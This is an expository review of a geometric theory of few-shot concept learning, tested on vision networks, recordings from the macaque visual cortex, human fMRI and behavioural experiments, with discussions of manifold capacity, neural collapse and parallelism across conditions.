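Most real tasks involve more than two concepts. If a learner has to choose among 20 and the error against each rival alone is 1.2%, the total error can be anywhere from 1.2% to 22%, depending on how much the mistakes against different rivals fall on the same test items. Sorscher and colleagues derived a version of the formula for several concepts that uses the same geometric quantities. Avidan and colleagues found that a few rivals account for most of the competition. In a language model, for example, the main rivals of "cookie" were "food" and "delicious".

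Finally, the derivation assumes that the activations stay fixed while the learner sees the examples. If training on the new examples changes the network's weights, the clouds move, and earlier measurements no longer describe them. The formula also does not directly apply to examples in a language model's prompt, because those examples change the activations too.

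## Tests in vision networks and the visual cortex

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on vision networks and on recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. In both cases, they simulated the learner on a computer using stored activations. They did not test concept learning in live monkeys or people, so the results show how well a simple readout could learn from these representations, but not whether a brain learns this way.

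### New categories in a trained network

The ResNet50's 1,000 training categories and the 1,000 new ones all came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 21,840 categories arranged in a tree. Sorscher and colleagues picked the new ones from the ends of the branches ("wildebeest", for example, but not "mammal"), left out abstract ones such as "pet", and drew 500 photographs of each. They tested each new category against every other, which gives 999,000 ordered pairs. For each pair, a prototype learner had to decide which of the two categories new photographs of the first belonged to, so guessing would be right half the time.

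| Representation | Examples of each category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last layer before the output | 5 | 98.6% |
| ResNet50, last layer before the output | 1 | 92.0% |
| Raw pixels | 5 | 66% |
| Untrained ResNet50 | 5 | 56% |

With five examples, the learner did only slightly better on the 1,000 categories the network was trained on than on new ones. The clouds for old and new categories also had similar geometry. The network had evidently learned features that are useful well beyond its training categories.

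However, the network had already trained on categories similar to some of the new ones, such as anteaters and badgers before coatis and numbats, and its accuracy on new categories rose with the number of training categories. Random pairs, such as a gull and a pizza, are also usually easy to tell apart, so we can learn little from these averages about harder pairs.

Networks that classified the training categories better also learned new ones better, with a correlation of 0.92. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions, also did well, so category labels weren't essential.

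These networks date from 2022 or earlier, but researchers still use the same readout with newer ones. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark for recognising marine molluscs, built prototypes from 1 to 20 images per class in five vision models. DINOv2 was the most accurate at every number of examples, reaching 83.35% with 20. The benchmark ranked the models but did not test the formula.

### Predicted and measured errors

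To test the formula, Sorscher and colleagues estimated each cloud's centroid and radii from its 500 photographs and computed a predicted error for every pair. They also ran the learner many times with different random examples and counted its mistakes, without adjusting the formula to fit the counts. The measured errors lay close to the predicted curve, and Li and colleagues later showed the same agreement for one, two and five examples. Hard pairs, such as laughing gull and black-backed gull, are more informative than easy ones, such as gull and pizza, for which almost any formula would predict few mistakes.

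The formula also helps explain why accuracy differs between pairs. With one example of each, the learner recognised 98% of purple finches when the alternative was a goldfinch. The centroids of these clouds are far apart, and the clouds are about equally large. The centroids for African violets and oxeye daisies are also far apart, but the violets vary more. Accuracy on the violets was 93%.

Errors can be much more common in one class than in the other, as they were for two flowering plants, prairie gentian and plumbago. With one example of each, the learner correctly classified 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. According to the formula, plumbagos vary so much that the average squared distance between two plumbago photographs is greater than the average squared distance between a plumbago and a prairie gentian. Reporting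 only the average accuracy, 65.5%, would hide the below-chance result for plumbagos.

Other learning rules produced similar asymmetries when there were few examples. Sorscher and colleagues proposed looking for the same pattern in people. People do judge similarity asymmetrically. According to *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), an ellipse seems more like a circle than a circle seems like an ellipse. But those judgements concern familiar shapes, not concepts just learned from one picture.

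### From names to pictures

The prototypes made from words, which reached 93.4% without any photographs, also test whether two separately trained systems arrange concepts alike. GloVe was trained only on text, and ResNet50 only on labelled images. The map between them only rotates, shifts and rescales, so it preserves the relative distances between the words. If "coati" were closer to "sidewalk" than to "badger" in GloVe, the map could not correct this.

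A rotation from GloVe's 300 dimensions into ResNet50's 2,048 still has about 570,000 adjustable numbers, so a good fit to the 1,000 training categories would prove little. The same map worked for 1,000 new names, which is better evidence. The errors on individual pairs also matched the fixed-prototype version of the formula.

Li and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a "fine-grained" semantic structure. The average accuracy is weak evidence that the structure is fine-grained, because a map that only separated plants, animals and artefacts would already distinguish many random pairs. Some names also contain a description, such as ImageNet's "numbat, banded anteater". Sorscher and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in a name, so the prototype for this supposedly unseen animal included the word "anteater", which names one of the training categories.

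### From the pixels to the last layer

Sorscher and colleagues then followed 100 categories through the layers of VGG19, ResNet50 and ResNet152. The error fell fairly steadily, but for different reasons in different parts of the networks.

| Quantity | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | roughly constant | rises sharply |
| Dimension | grows greatly | shrinks |
| Signal-noise overlap | falls sharply | rises slightly |

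Through the early layers, the clouds spread over more dimensions and vary less along the lines between their centroids. Both trends reverse in the late layers, which by itself would increase the error, but the centroids move so far apart relative to the clouds' size that the error keeps falling.

Shang and colleagues offer an explanation for why dimension falls as signal rises. Their networks trained on 35 visual rules, and the activations for these rules varied mostly along 35 directions. As the signal for unseen rules increased, the clouds for those rules moved into the space spanned by these directions. Confining the clouds to the directions that separate the training rules could pull the centroids apart, but it leaves each cloud fewer dimensions in which to vary.

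They also used the formula as a training objective, rewarding a high signal-to-noise ratio for the training rules. This raised the dimension and lowered the overlap compared with standard training, but the error on unseen rules, 16.2%, was statistically indistinguishable from that of standard training. An objective that only pulled examples towards their prototypes gave an error of 22.7%.

Dimension does not rise and then fall in every network. It did in ResNet50 on the visual rules too, but in a vision transformer it stayed low throughout, with a slight increase near the end. A network that compares pictures in pairs compressed its clouds first and expanded them later. All four networks in the study learned the same task, so the differences probably come from their architectures.

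### Recordings from the macaque cortex

In primates, visual information passes from the retina through areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to whole objects. Sorscher and colleagues used existing recordings from monkeys at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, where each site may reflect the activity of several neurons. The monkeys had seen 64 computer-generated objects, each in 50 pictures, with its position, size and rotation varied against unrelated natural backgrounds. The researchers averaged the responses to each picture over about 50 viewings. They had no recordings from V1, so they simulated it with a bank of image filters.

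The formula again predicted which pairs of objects the simulated learner would confuse. With five examples, average accuracy was just above chance for the pixels and the simulated V1, 69% for V4 and 84% for IT. AlexNet, a 2012 network, reached 80% on the same pictures, and ResNet50 reached 93%. The grey, artificial pictures may explain part of the shortfall from 98.6%. AlexNet scored 94% on new ImageNet categories, and the researchers expect IT to do better on natural photographs too.

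Accuracy increased from stage to stage in both the cortex and the networks, but the clouds changed differently. In the networks, dimension peaked at the layer that best predicts V4 activity and then fell. In the cortex, it was lowest in V4 and rose again in IT. Overlap showed the opposite pattern, peaking in V4 in the cortex. A stronger signal in V4 made up for the disadvantages of low dimension and high overlap.

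The comparison used the same pictures for the network and V4, and reduced each network layer to as many numbers as there were recording sites. Other ways of measuring dimension gave consistent results. A layer can thus be the best available predictor of V4 and still have clouds of a very different shape from V4's, because a linear prediction can ignore any dimensions of the layer that V4 lacks.

It is better established that V4 has a lower dimension than the matching network layer than that dimension follows the whole sequence of compression and expansion. The drop from V1 to V4 was found by comparing a simulation of V1 with recordings from V4. Li and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, later wrote that dimension "remains low throughout V4 and IT", which emphasizes the final rise less. Not all brains differ from networks in this way. *An image-computable model of speeded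 decision-making* cites evidence that dimension expands and then contracts along the visual areas of rats, as it does in networks trained to classify images.

### How many neurons a readout needs

Sorscher and colleagues repeated the simulations with random subsets of the inputs to find out how few are enough. In both ResNet50 and IT, a readout with about 200 inputs performed almost as well as one with all of them. The estimated dimension levelled off at about 35 in ResNet50 and 12 in IT.

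The IT data included only 168 sites, so the claim about 200 neurons requires a slight extrapolation. This is safe if the true dimension is near 12, because using 168 inputs would then reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by only 3%. Comparing ResNet50's dimension of 35 with IT's 12 is riskier, because the ResNet50 figure comes from photographs of natural categories and the IT figure from single rendered objects, which vary in fewer ways. The choice of images may therefore explain some of the difference.

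*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) develops a related theory for factors, such as an object's position, instead of categories. A task might be to separate chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right. The paper's formula also has four geometric terms, including the participation ratio, and it accurately predicted the errors of a simulated readout from V4 and IT. The recordings, of responses to 64 objects, appear to be the same as in the earlier work.

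### Brain scans of people looking at photographs

St-Yves and colleagues applied the original formula to brain activity from eight people, who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In this study, an activation is a list of responses from small blocks of tissue called voxels. They formed clouds for 12 broad concepts, such as food, sport and vehicles, with 580 activity patterns per concept. The formula predicted the error of five-shot learning very accurately, which extends the result to another species, another kind of measurement and natural pictures.

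They also trained a neural network to predict each person's brain activity from an image, and used it to generate responses to ImageNet photographs that nobody had seen in the scanner. These predicted responses covered about a million pairs of concepts without the noise of repeated scans, but they are not measurements. The real scans gave qualitatively similar results with lower signal-to-noise ratios.

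Errors fell from V1 towards higher areas and became more symmetric. The improvement came from the signal, which had a correlation of 0.48 with the signal-to-noise ratio across brain areas. Dimension had a correlation of −0.25 with the ratio, so areas with better representations tended to have lower-dimensional clouds. The late layers of image networks showed a similar pattern to the brain, but in the first half of the layers, dimension had a correlation of 0.40 with the ratio and signal had almost none.

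St-Yves and colleagues found no sign of the expansion that Sorscher's group had seen between V4 and IT. They list several possible reasons, including the species and the choice of brain areas. Each voxel also pools the activity of many neurons, so fMRI probably underestimates dimension. That makes the absolute values hard to compare with those from electrodes, but it doesn't explain why the trend across areas differs.

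Most of the gain in signal-to-noise ratio came between the pixels and V2. Signal and dimension varied considerably among the higher areas, but their effects largely cancelled out. The two were also strongly negatively related across layers in untrained networks, which suggests that the trade-off is a general property of such clouds rather than a result of learning. The researchers can only speculate about why brains rely on signal where early network layers rely on dimension. One possible reason is that neurons, unlike most artificial networks, are noisy, and high-dimensional representations can amplify noise.

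### People learning new objects

None of this shows that people learn by averaging. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, came closer to testing whether they do. They showed people a picture of one of two unfamiliar computer-generated objects for a fifth of a second, asked them to press one of two keys, and told them whether they were right. Seventy people worked on 64 pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each pair and no picture repeated.

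The researchers compared the learning curves with those of 2,408 models, each combining a fixed layer of a vision network with one of seven simple rules for adjusting a readout. All seven rules add a multiple of the current activation to the weights for the chosen key. If the multiple were always 1 after a correct choice and −1 after a mistake, the difference between the two keys' weights would equal the difference between the summed activations for the two objects. This would match prototype learning, apart from the threshold and the effect of unequal numbers of examples.

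The accuracy of the best 1% of the models typically differed from human accuracy by about 8 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected from measurement noise alone. These models also tended to be less accurate on the pairs that people found difficult. The choice of layer accounted for 99.8% of the differences between the models' scores, and the choice of rule for less than 0.1%. This supports the geometric theory's emphasis on representations, although the study did not measure the clouds.

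Every model did worse than people over the first five trials, though many caught up later. In a second experiment, people saw only one picture of each object before the test. They did better than the best models when the researchers changed the object's size, blurred the picture, added noise or deleted parts of the object. The models may fall short because their fixed layers only approximate human vision, or because people do something more than adjust a readout.

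Shang and colleagues tested 25 people on the visual rules. People made errors on 27.0% of trials, and the most accurate of the four networks made errors on 26.8% of the same trials. Across 13 pairs of rules, this network's errors correlated at 0.62 with people's errors and at 0.90 with the time people took. Because the formula predicts this network's errors, the geometry is indirectly related to human difficulty. However, 13 pairs is a small sample, and the other three networks did not match people as well.

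*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults saw one or three examples of a made-up word and chose which of 24 pictures it also applied to. Vera measured each picture's distance from the average of the examples in eight trained networks, including versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP. Among pictures of the same general kind as the examples, people were less likely to choose those further from the average in all eight networks. In the smaller DINOv2 model, the odds of choosing a picture were about 24 times lower for each additional standard deviation of distance. But they were also 3 times lower when distance was measured in an untrained network, so the relationship does not depend entirely on what the networks learned.

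Distance from the average also failed to explain how people used the variety of the examples. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to only 1.1% of the most distantly related pictures, such as other animals. After three different animals, they extended it to 77.5%, although the average distances of these pictures from the examples had changed only modestly. The task differs from telling two concepts apart, because people learned one word at a time and had to decide how broadly it applied. Still, they evidently used the spread of the examples, which a prototype discards and which is the kind of information that could correct the bias against plumbagos.

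## When high dimension helps and when it hurts

In the few-shot formula, a concept is easier to learn if its cloud spreads over more dimensions. An earlier paper, *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017), showed that a readout can keep more concepts apart when their clouds have fewer dimensions. The two results are compatible because they describe different tasks.

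### How many clouds one boundary can sort

Suppose a layer of N neurons contains P concept manifolds with random positions and orientations, and a coin toss labels each concept plus or minus. Gulls and pizzas might both be plus, and coatis minus. A linear readout whose boundary passes through the origin succeeds only if every point of every manifold falls on the correct side. In large layers, such a readout almost always exists if the number of concepts per neuron, P/N, is below a threshold called the manifold capacity, α, and almost never exists above it.

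If each cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each cloud instead extends without limit in D directions, the weight vector has to be perpendicular to all of these directions, or some points would end up on the wrong side. For P clouds, this uses up PD of the N dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points. Separation is possible up to P = 2(N − PD), so the capacity P/N is 2/(1 + 2D).

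Real clouds lie between these extremes. Let R be the radius of a cloud divided by the distance of its centre from the origin. For clouds with many dimensions (about five are enough in practice), Chung and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx \int_{-\infty}^{k} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(k-t)^2\,dt, \qquad k = \frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}$$

When R√D is large, this simplifies to

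$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

so doubling the dimension halves the capacity.

The table shows what the integral and the few-shot formula give for the same clouds in a layer of 2,048 numbers. All examples of a concept are equally far from its centre, and R² is 2. The centres point in random directions, so the squared distance between two of them is also about 2, which gives a signal of 1.

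| Dimension of each cloud | Capacity | Concepts separable under random labels | Predicted one-shot error on a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | about 470 | 13% |
| 35 | 0.041 | about 84 | 0.2% |

At equal radius, the layer can hold more than five times as many low-dimensional concepts as high-dimensional ones, but a learner who sees one example of each concept makes far more mistakes on the low-dimensional ones.

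A neuron that responds only to gulls has to separate one cloud from all the others, which is easier than separating clouds with random labels. Chung and colleagues find that capacity rises when few labels are positive, provided that the positive share multiplied by R² is far below 1. This product is 0.002 for the clouds in the table when one concept in 1,000 is positive.

The dimension in the capacity formula depends on anchor points, the points of each cloud that determine where the boundary must lie, so it can also differ from the participation ratio. For example, a cloud with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has a participation ratio of about 14 at any size. Its dimension for capacity is also about 14 while the cloud is small, but approaches 200 as the cloud grows, because the short axes then constrain the boundary too.

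In a trained network, N is fixed, so researchers project the clouds into smaller and smaller random subspaces until a flat boundary can separate them only half the time. Dividing P by the number of dimensions left gives the capacity. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for vision networks, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) uses it while a language model reasons.

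### Worst points and typical points

Capacity depends on the worst point of each cloud. If the readout's weight vector is scaled so that its component along a typical direction is about 1, its components along a cloud's D axes form a vector of length about √D. A point of the cloud that lies exactly along this vector shifts the readout by about R√D, while a typical point shifts it by about R, whatever the dimension. With 35 dimensions, the worst point shifts the readout about six times as far as a typical one. A readout that must classify every point correctly has to allow for the worst points of all P clouds at once, even if hardly any photographs land there. Finding such a readout requires knowing the full extent of every cloud.

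A few-shot learner must distinguish one new pair of concepts using only a few examples, and it needs to classify typical items correctly. Its main difficulty is that the examples may be unrepresentative, which causes the noise term 1/(Dm) in the few-shot formula. This term shrinks as the dimension D grows, because random deviations are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, and as the number of examples m grows, because their deviations partly cancel.

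In this term, dimension and the number of examples can substitute for each other, so seven examples in 5 dimensions leave as much noise as one example in 35 dimensions. With many examples, the advantage of high dimension mostly disappears, although a cloud that varies in many directions also tends to vary less along the line between the centroids. Sorscher and colleagues describe the conflict as a design trade-off, because the same brain area has to recognise many familiar concepts and learn new ones quickly. How neural circuits handle this trade-off is an open question.

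### Averages, stored examples and margins

Prototype learning is one way to use the examples. Exemplar learning stores all of them and assigns a new item to the concept of the nearest one. Maximum-margin learning, the method behind support vector machines, chooses the flat boundary farthest from the closest examples. With one example of each concept, all three rules draw the same boundary, halfway between the two examples.

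With more examples the rules differ. Sorscher and colleagues compared them on the ResNet50 clouds, which they reduced to their D largest principal components. Exemplar learning overtook prototype learning only when the number of examples reached about

$$m = e^{D/10}$$

This is 7 examples for 20 dimensions and 55 for 40. The researchers derived the exponential form from their theory and fitted the constant 10. D is the number of components they kept, so one cannot substitute a participation ratio for it. When D and m were large, both rules made almost no mistakes, so the choice between them matters little in that range, and the researchers compared signal-to-noise ratios instead of error rates.

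The growth is exponential because a stored example is especially useful only if it resembles the test item. The chance that two random deviations in D dimensions have a cosine above c is at most about exp(−c²D/2). A learner therefore needs at least about 12 stored examples in 20 dimensions, and 150 in 40, to expect one with a cosine above 0.5. With fewer examples, the nearest one is hardly nearer than the rest, and relying on it alone discards the information in the others. Many exemplar models also let more distant examples contribute, but this brought little improvement in these tests.

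Maximum-margin learning matched prototype learning up to about eight examples and beat it after that. The two match early on because, when the deviations of all examples are perpendicular to one another and equally long, no example is closer to the boundary than any other. The maximum-margin rule then weights them all equally, which yields the difference of the averages, as in prototype learning. With more examples, maximum-margin learning can also pick up the directions in which the clouds vary and tilt the boundary to avoid signal-noise overlap. It can eventually reach zero error if a flat boundary separates the clouds, whereas the prototype learner's error levels off. However, it has to store every example instead of a running average.

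Psychologists have argued for about 40 years over whether people represent a concept by an average of its examples or by remembered instances. Laboratory experiments tended to favour remembered instances, but most used artificial stimuli that varied along a few dimensions, and gave many examples. Exemplar learning is also more accurate on network representations under those conditions. Sorscher and colleagues conclude that averaging is more accurate for natural concepts and few examples. This difference could explain the experimental results, but it doesn't show how people learn natural concepts, because people don't necessarily use the most accurate rule. Accuracy also could not distinguish an average from a maximum-margin boundary below about eight examples.

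An old complaint against prototypes is that they can misclassify the examples they were averaged from. Suppose one concept has examples at 0, 1 and 11 on a line, and another has examples at 12, 13 and 14. The averages are 4 and 13, so the boundary lies halfway between them at 8.5, and the example at 11 falls on the wrong side. A threshold of 11.5 would separate the two concepts.

In high dimensions this rarely happens, because each example pulls the prototype towards itself. With m examples, this pull adds R²/m to the example's margin, while the other examples add random noise of about R²√(m − 1)/(m√D). For five examples in 40 dimensions, the pull is 0.2R² and the noise only 0.06R². In two dimensions, the noise is 0.28R² and can exceed the pull. Sorscher and colleagues found such mistakes on the ResNet50 clouds only with few dimensions and many examples.

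### When classes shrink to points

Training can shrink the cloud for each familiar concept towards a single point. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Late in a classifier's training, the activations for each class gather around their average, and the class averages become equally far from their common centre and from one another. They form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. For C classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from the common centre, is −1/(C − 1), or about −0.001 for 1,000 classes.

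This is ideal for the classes in the training data. It may work less well for a new concept, because nothing forces that concept's examples to gather at one point. A network that represents everything as either "badger" or "anteater" might place some coatis with the badgers and others with the anteaters.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse carries over to new classes if the training classes are numerous. They measure it by

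$$V = \frac{R_a^2 + R_b^2}{2\,\|x_a - x_b\|^2}$$

which is 1 divided by the signal when the two clouds have equal radii. Their proof treats classes the way learning theory usually treats examples, as random draws from a larger population. If V is small on average for enough training classes, it should also be small for new classes from the same population. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training classes, as long as the network keeps the centres apart.

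They also show that, for k classes and n examples of each, the expected error of a nearest-average classifier is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac1n\right)$$

This guarantee is very loose. For one-shot learning of a pair, it ensures better accuracy than guessing only if the signal exceeds 64. The few-shot formula predicts an error of 0.2% for the table's 35-dimensional clouds, whose signal is only 1. Galanti and colleagues obtain much stronger bounds by assuming the clouds are Gaussian.

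In these experiments, networks were trained on 5 to 60 classes of small images and then tested on other classes. Networks with more training classes had a lower V on the new classes and learned them better from five examples. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) reports the same pattern. However, networks with more training classes also tended to have a higher V on those classes, because more classes are harder to fit. Weaker collapse on familiar classes therefore tended to accompany stronger collapse on new ones. Tight clouds for new concepts help almost by definition, but it is disputed whether collapsing the familiar ones produces them.

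Training for longer did not always help either. Galanti and colleagues also selected a network from the first 60 epochs (passes through the data) to avoid overfitting to the training classes. This raised accuracy in all six comparisons, for example from 72.4% to 74.7% on five-shot learning with Mini-ImageNet.

### Evidence that collapse harms transfer

Chou and colleagues tested whether the geometry of old classes predicts performance on new ones. They trained several kinds of network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with many combinations of settings, and fitted a linear readout for the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the old classes differed widely on the new ones, and those with low-dimensional clouds for the old classes did worse.

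Low values of a measure called utility also predicted poor transfer. Utility measures whether compressing the clouds still makes them easier to separate. It approaches zero as the clouds shrink to points, because capacity cannot exceed 2 however small the clouds are.

They then applied both measures to 20 networks that the software library PyTorch offers in two versions. The newer version is always more accurate on ImageNet. For one RegNet model, for example, ImageNet accuracy rises from 78.0% in the older version to 80.9% in the newer one, while the dimension of its clouds falls from 11.1 to 8.6. With a new readout for types of aircraft, the newer version is only 25.9% accurate, compared with 42.8% for the older one.

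For 14 of the networks, the measures gave a clear prediction of which version was better, and the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of these. But the measures predicted the older version for 13 of the 14 networks, and always choosing the older version would have been right 67% of the time, so the geometry added little to that simple rule. For the largest vision transformer, the prediction was right in only one of nine comparisons.

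High dimension alone is not a sign of a good representation, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds and generalise poorly. Chou and colleagues restrict their advice to trained networks of similar accuracy. They also fitted the new readouts on whole training sets, so their results reflect what information the activations retain, not the noise from having few examples.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two of a network's layers, an encoder and the projector that follows it. In the table, a lower spread means stronger collapse, and the transfer error is an average over eight datasets.

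| Classifier and layer | Spread within classes | Error on familiar classes | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable classifier, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Trainable classifier, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| Fixed simplex classifier, projector | 0.09 | 13.6% | 84.4% |
| Fixed simplex classifier, encoder | 3.79 | 16.4% | 57.4% |

In both networks, the more collapsed layer performs better on familiar classes but much worse on new ones. However, the least collapsed layer does not transfer best, so the degree of collapse cannot fully explain how well a layer transfers.

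Results from other work are also mixed. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that limiting collapse during training improves transfer, up to a point. But *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) found that objectives that encourage collapse produced better features for eight other datasets.

Part of the disagreement may come from counting all variation within a class instead of only the directional variance, which is the part along the line between two class centres. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* tracked both for four methods that train without labels. The directional variance fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the total variation decreased only modestly. Such a network keeps variation that is useless for one distinction but may be needed for another, whereas complete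 collapse onto one set of labels removes that variation.

### Codes for many related tasks

The same paper proves that one representation can support several independent distinctions only if it gives them nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose a network separated both circles from squares and red from blue along the same line. Because the circles would include both red and blue ones, they would be spread widely along the line that should separate them from the squares. For two independent yes-or-no distinctions with equally distant centres, the cosine between the directions is at most 2√V, where V here is the directional variance, so a variance of 0.01 limits the cosine to 0.2. In a network trained on synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for different properties started out overlapping and became nearly perpendicular.

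Wakhloo and colleagues asked which code would be best for such a family of tasks. In their theory, the inputs depend on a few hidden variables, and each task divides the space of these variables with a flat boundary. A learner sees p examples and computes a readout that, for balanced labels, is the difference of the two averages. Four quantities determine its average error:

| Quantity | What it measures | Effect with many examples |
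|---|---|---|
| Neural-latent correlation | How strongly activity follows the hidden variables | disappears |
| Dimension | Participation ratio of all activity | disappears |
| Signal-signal factorisation | Whether different variables have perpendicular directions of equal variance | remains |
| Signal-noise factorisation | Whether noise stays out of those directions | remains |

The best code gives each hidden variable its own perpendicular direction, but the directions differ in variance. With few examples, the code should compress the variables that usually matter little for the labels. As the number of examples grows, it should expand those variables, which raises its dimension.

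This seems to reverse the few-shot result, in which high dimension helps most when examples are scarce. The difference is what the added dimensions contain. In Sorscher and colleagues' formula, a cloud's variation can spread over more directions while its radius and the distance between the centres stay the same. In Wakhloo and colleagues' theory, higher dimension is also better if everything else stays equal, but amplifying weak variables to raise a code's dimension lowers the correlation between the code's activity and the variables that matter most.

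Such variables are risky for a learner with little data because of chance correlations. Among 10 examples, a variable unrelated to the labels will typically still have a correlation of about 0.3 with them. Among 1,000 examples, this falls to about 0.03. A variable with a true correlation of 0.1 is therefore hard to distinguish from chance with 10 examples but becomes useful with 1,000. Wakhloo and colleagues predict that task-related brain activity should become higher-dimensional as an animal learns tasks with a complex hidden structure.

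## Directions that stay parallel across conditions

In the best code of Wakhloo and colleagues, each hidden variable has its own direction. A direction helps a learner most if it stays the same when the other variables change. A learner who was taught to tell squares from circles using only red shapes can then sort blue shapes without any labelled blue examples. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured this property in two ways, with the parallelism score and cross-condition generalisation performance.

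### Two stimuli in two contexts

Suppose a network sees stimulus A or B in context 1 or 2, and its activations for each of the four conditions cluster tightly around one point. If A is at (0, 0) in context 1 and (4, 0) in context 2, and B is at (0, 4) in context 1 and (4, 4) in context 2, the four points are the corners of a square.

The displacement from context 1 to context 2 is (4, 0) for both stimuli, so the parallelism score, which is the cosine between the two displacements, is 1. Cross-condition generalisation is the average accuracy of a context readout that is fitted on one stimulus and tested on the other. The readout fitted on A has its boundary where the first number is 2, and it classifies both B points correctly. The readout fitted on B also classifies both A points correctly, so the average accuracy is 100%. Ordinary decoding is an easier test, because the readout is fitted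 on some trials from all four conditions and tested on other trials from the same conditions.

The table shows the effect of moving only the last corner, B in context 2. The other three points have a third coordinate of zero.

| B in context 2 | Parallelism score | Ordinary decoding | Cross-condition generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (4, 4, 3) | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
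| (3, 6, 0) | 0.83 | 100% | 75% |
| (1, 8, 0) | 0.24 | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the displacement for B is (1, 4). The readout fitted on A assigns both B points to context 1, because their first numbers, 0 and 1, are below 2. The readout fitted on B also assigns both A points to context 1, so transfer is no better than guessing. A readout with weights (3, 1) and a threshold of 8 sorts all four points correctly, so the activations do contain the context, but a learner who has seen only one stimulus cannot find a readout that works for the other.

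The middle rows have almost the same parallelism score but different transfer, so neither measure can replace the other. Transfer can fail even when the score is 1. If B were at (8, 4) in context 1 and (12, 4) in context 2, the displacements would still be parallel, but both points would lie on the same side of the boundary learned from A. The learner would have to move the boundary midway between the new points, which requires activations from the new condition but no labels.

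With eight conditions, four in each context, there are four displacements v₁ to v₄. The parallelism score averages the cosines of all six pairs of them:

$$\text{parallelism} = \max_{\text{pairings}}\;\frac16\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The maximum runs over the 24 ways of pairing the conditions of one context with those of the other. To measure cross-condition generalisation, one can fit the readout on three conditions from each context, test it on the remaining two, and average over all 16 choices of held-out conditions.

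### A graded version of the displacement claim

The parallelism score measures how close a concept comes to being a direction in the displacement sense. Under Park and colleagues' definition, every counterfactual pair must differ by a positive multiple of one vector. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) prove in *How are linear representations learned?* that, for two concepts with two values each, this holds exactly when the score is 1. An invertible linear change of coordinates keeps parallel vectors parallel, so it preserves a score of 1, though it can change a score of 0.5.

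The score applies to the centres of conditions rather than to individual pairs of words. It uses the best pairing, so it can be high merely because the two contexts lie in distant regions. Fournier and colleagues described this problem for word analogies, but it matters less here because a readout of the context would still transfer.

Yang and colleagues also relate parallelism to the error of a transferred readout. Let u be the displacement between circles and squares among the blue shapes, θ its angle to the displacement among the red ones, and σ the standard deviation of the blue activations along the red direction. If the boundary is halfway between the blue centres and the scores are roughly normal, the error on blue shapes is

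$$\text{error} \approx H\!\left(\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\cos\theta\right)$$

This error is the same as the few-shot error with unlimited examples, except that the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the error is 0.13% for parallel directions, 6.7% for a cosine of 0.5 and 50% for perpendicular directions.

A negative cosine makes the readout worse than guessing. For example, in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a readout that distinguished left from right for a person's own position on a screen was 73% accurate for the prey the person had chosen, but only 32% accurate for the prey they had not chosen. The neurons also encoded the unchosen prey's position, but with left and right reversed.

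### A hidden context in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to hold or release a button in response to four images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without warning. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They had evidently inferred the switch instead of relearning each image separately.

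The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before the neurons responded to the next image, a readout of the context transferred to new conditions in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding of the context was still about 90% accurate after the image appeared, but transfer fell to chance, as in the last row of the table.

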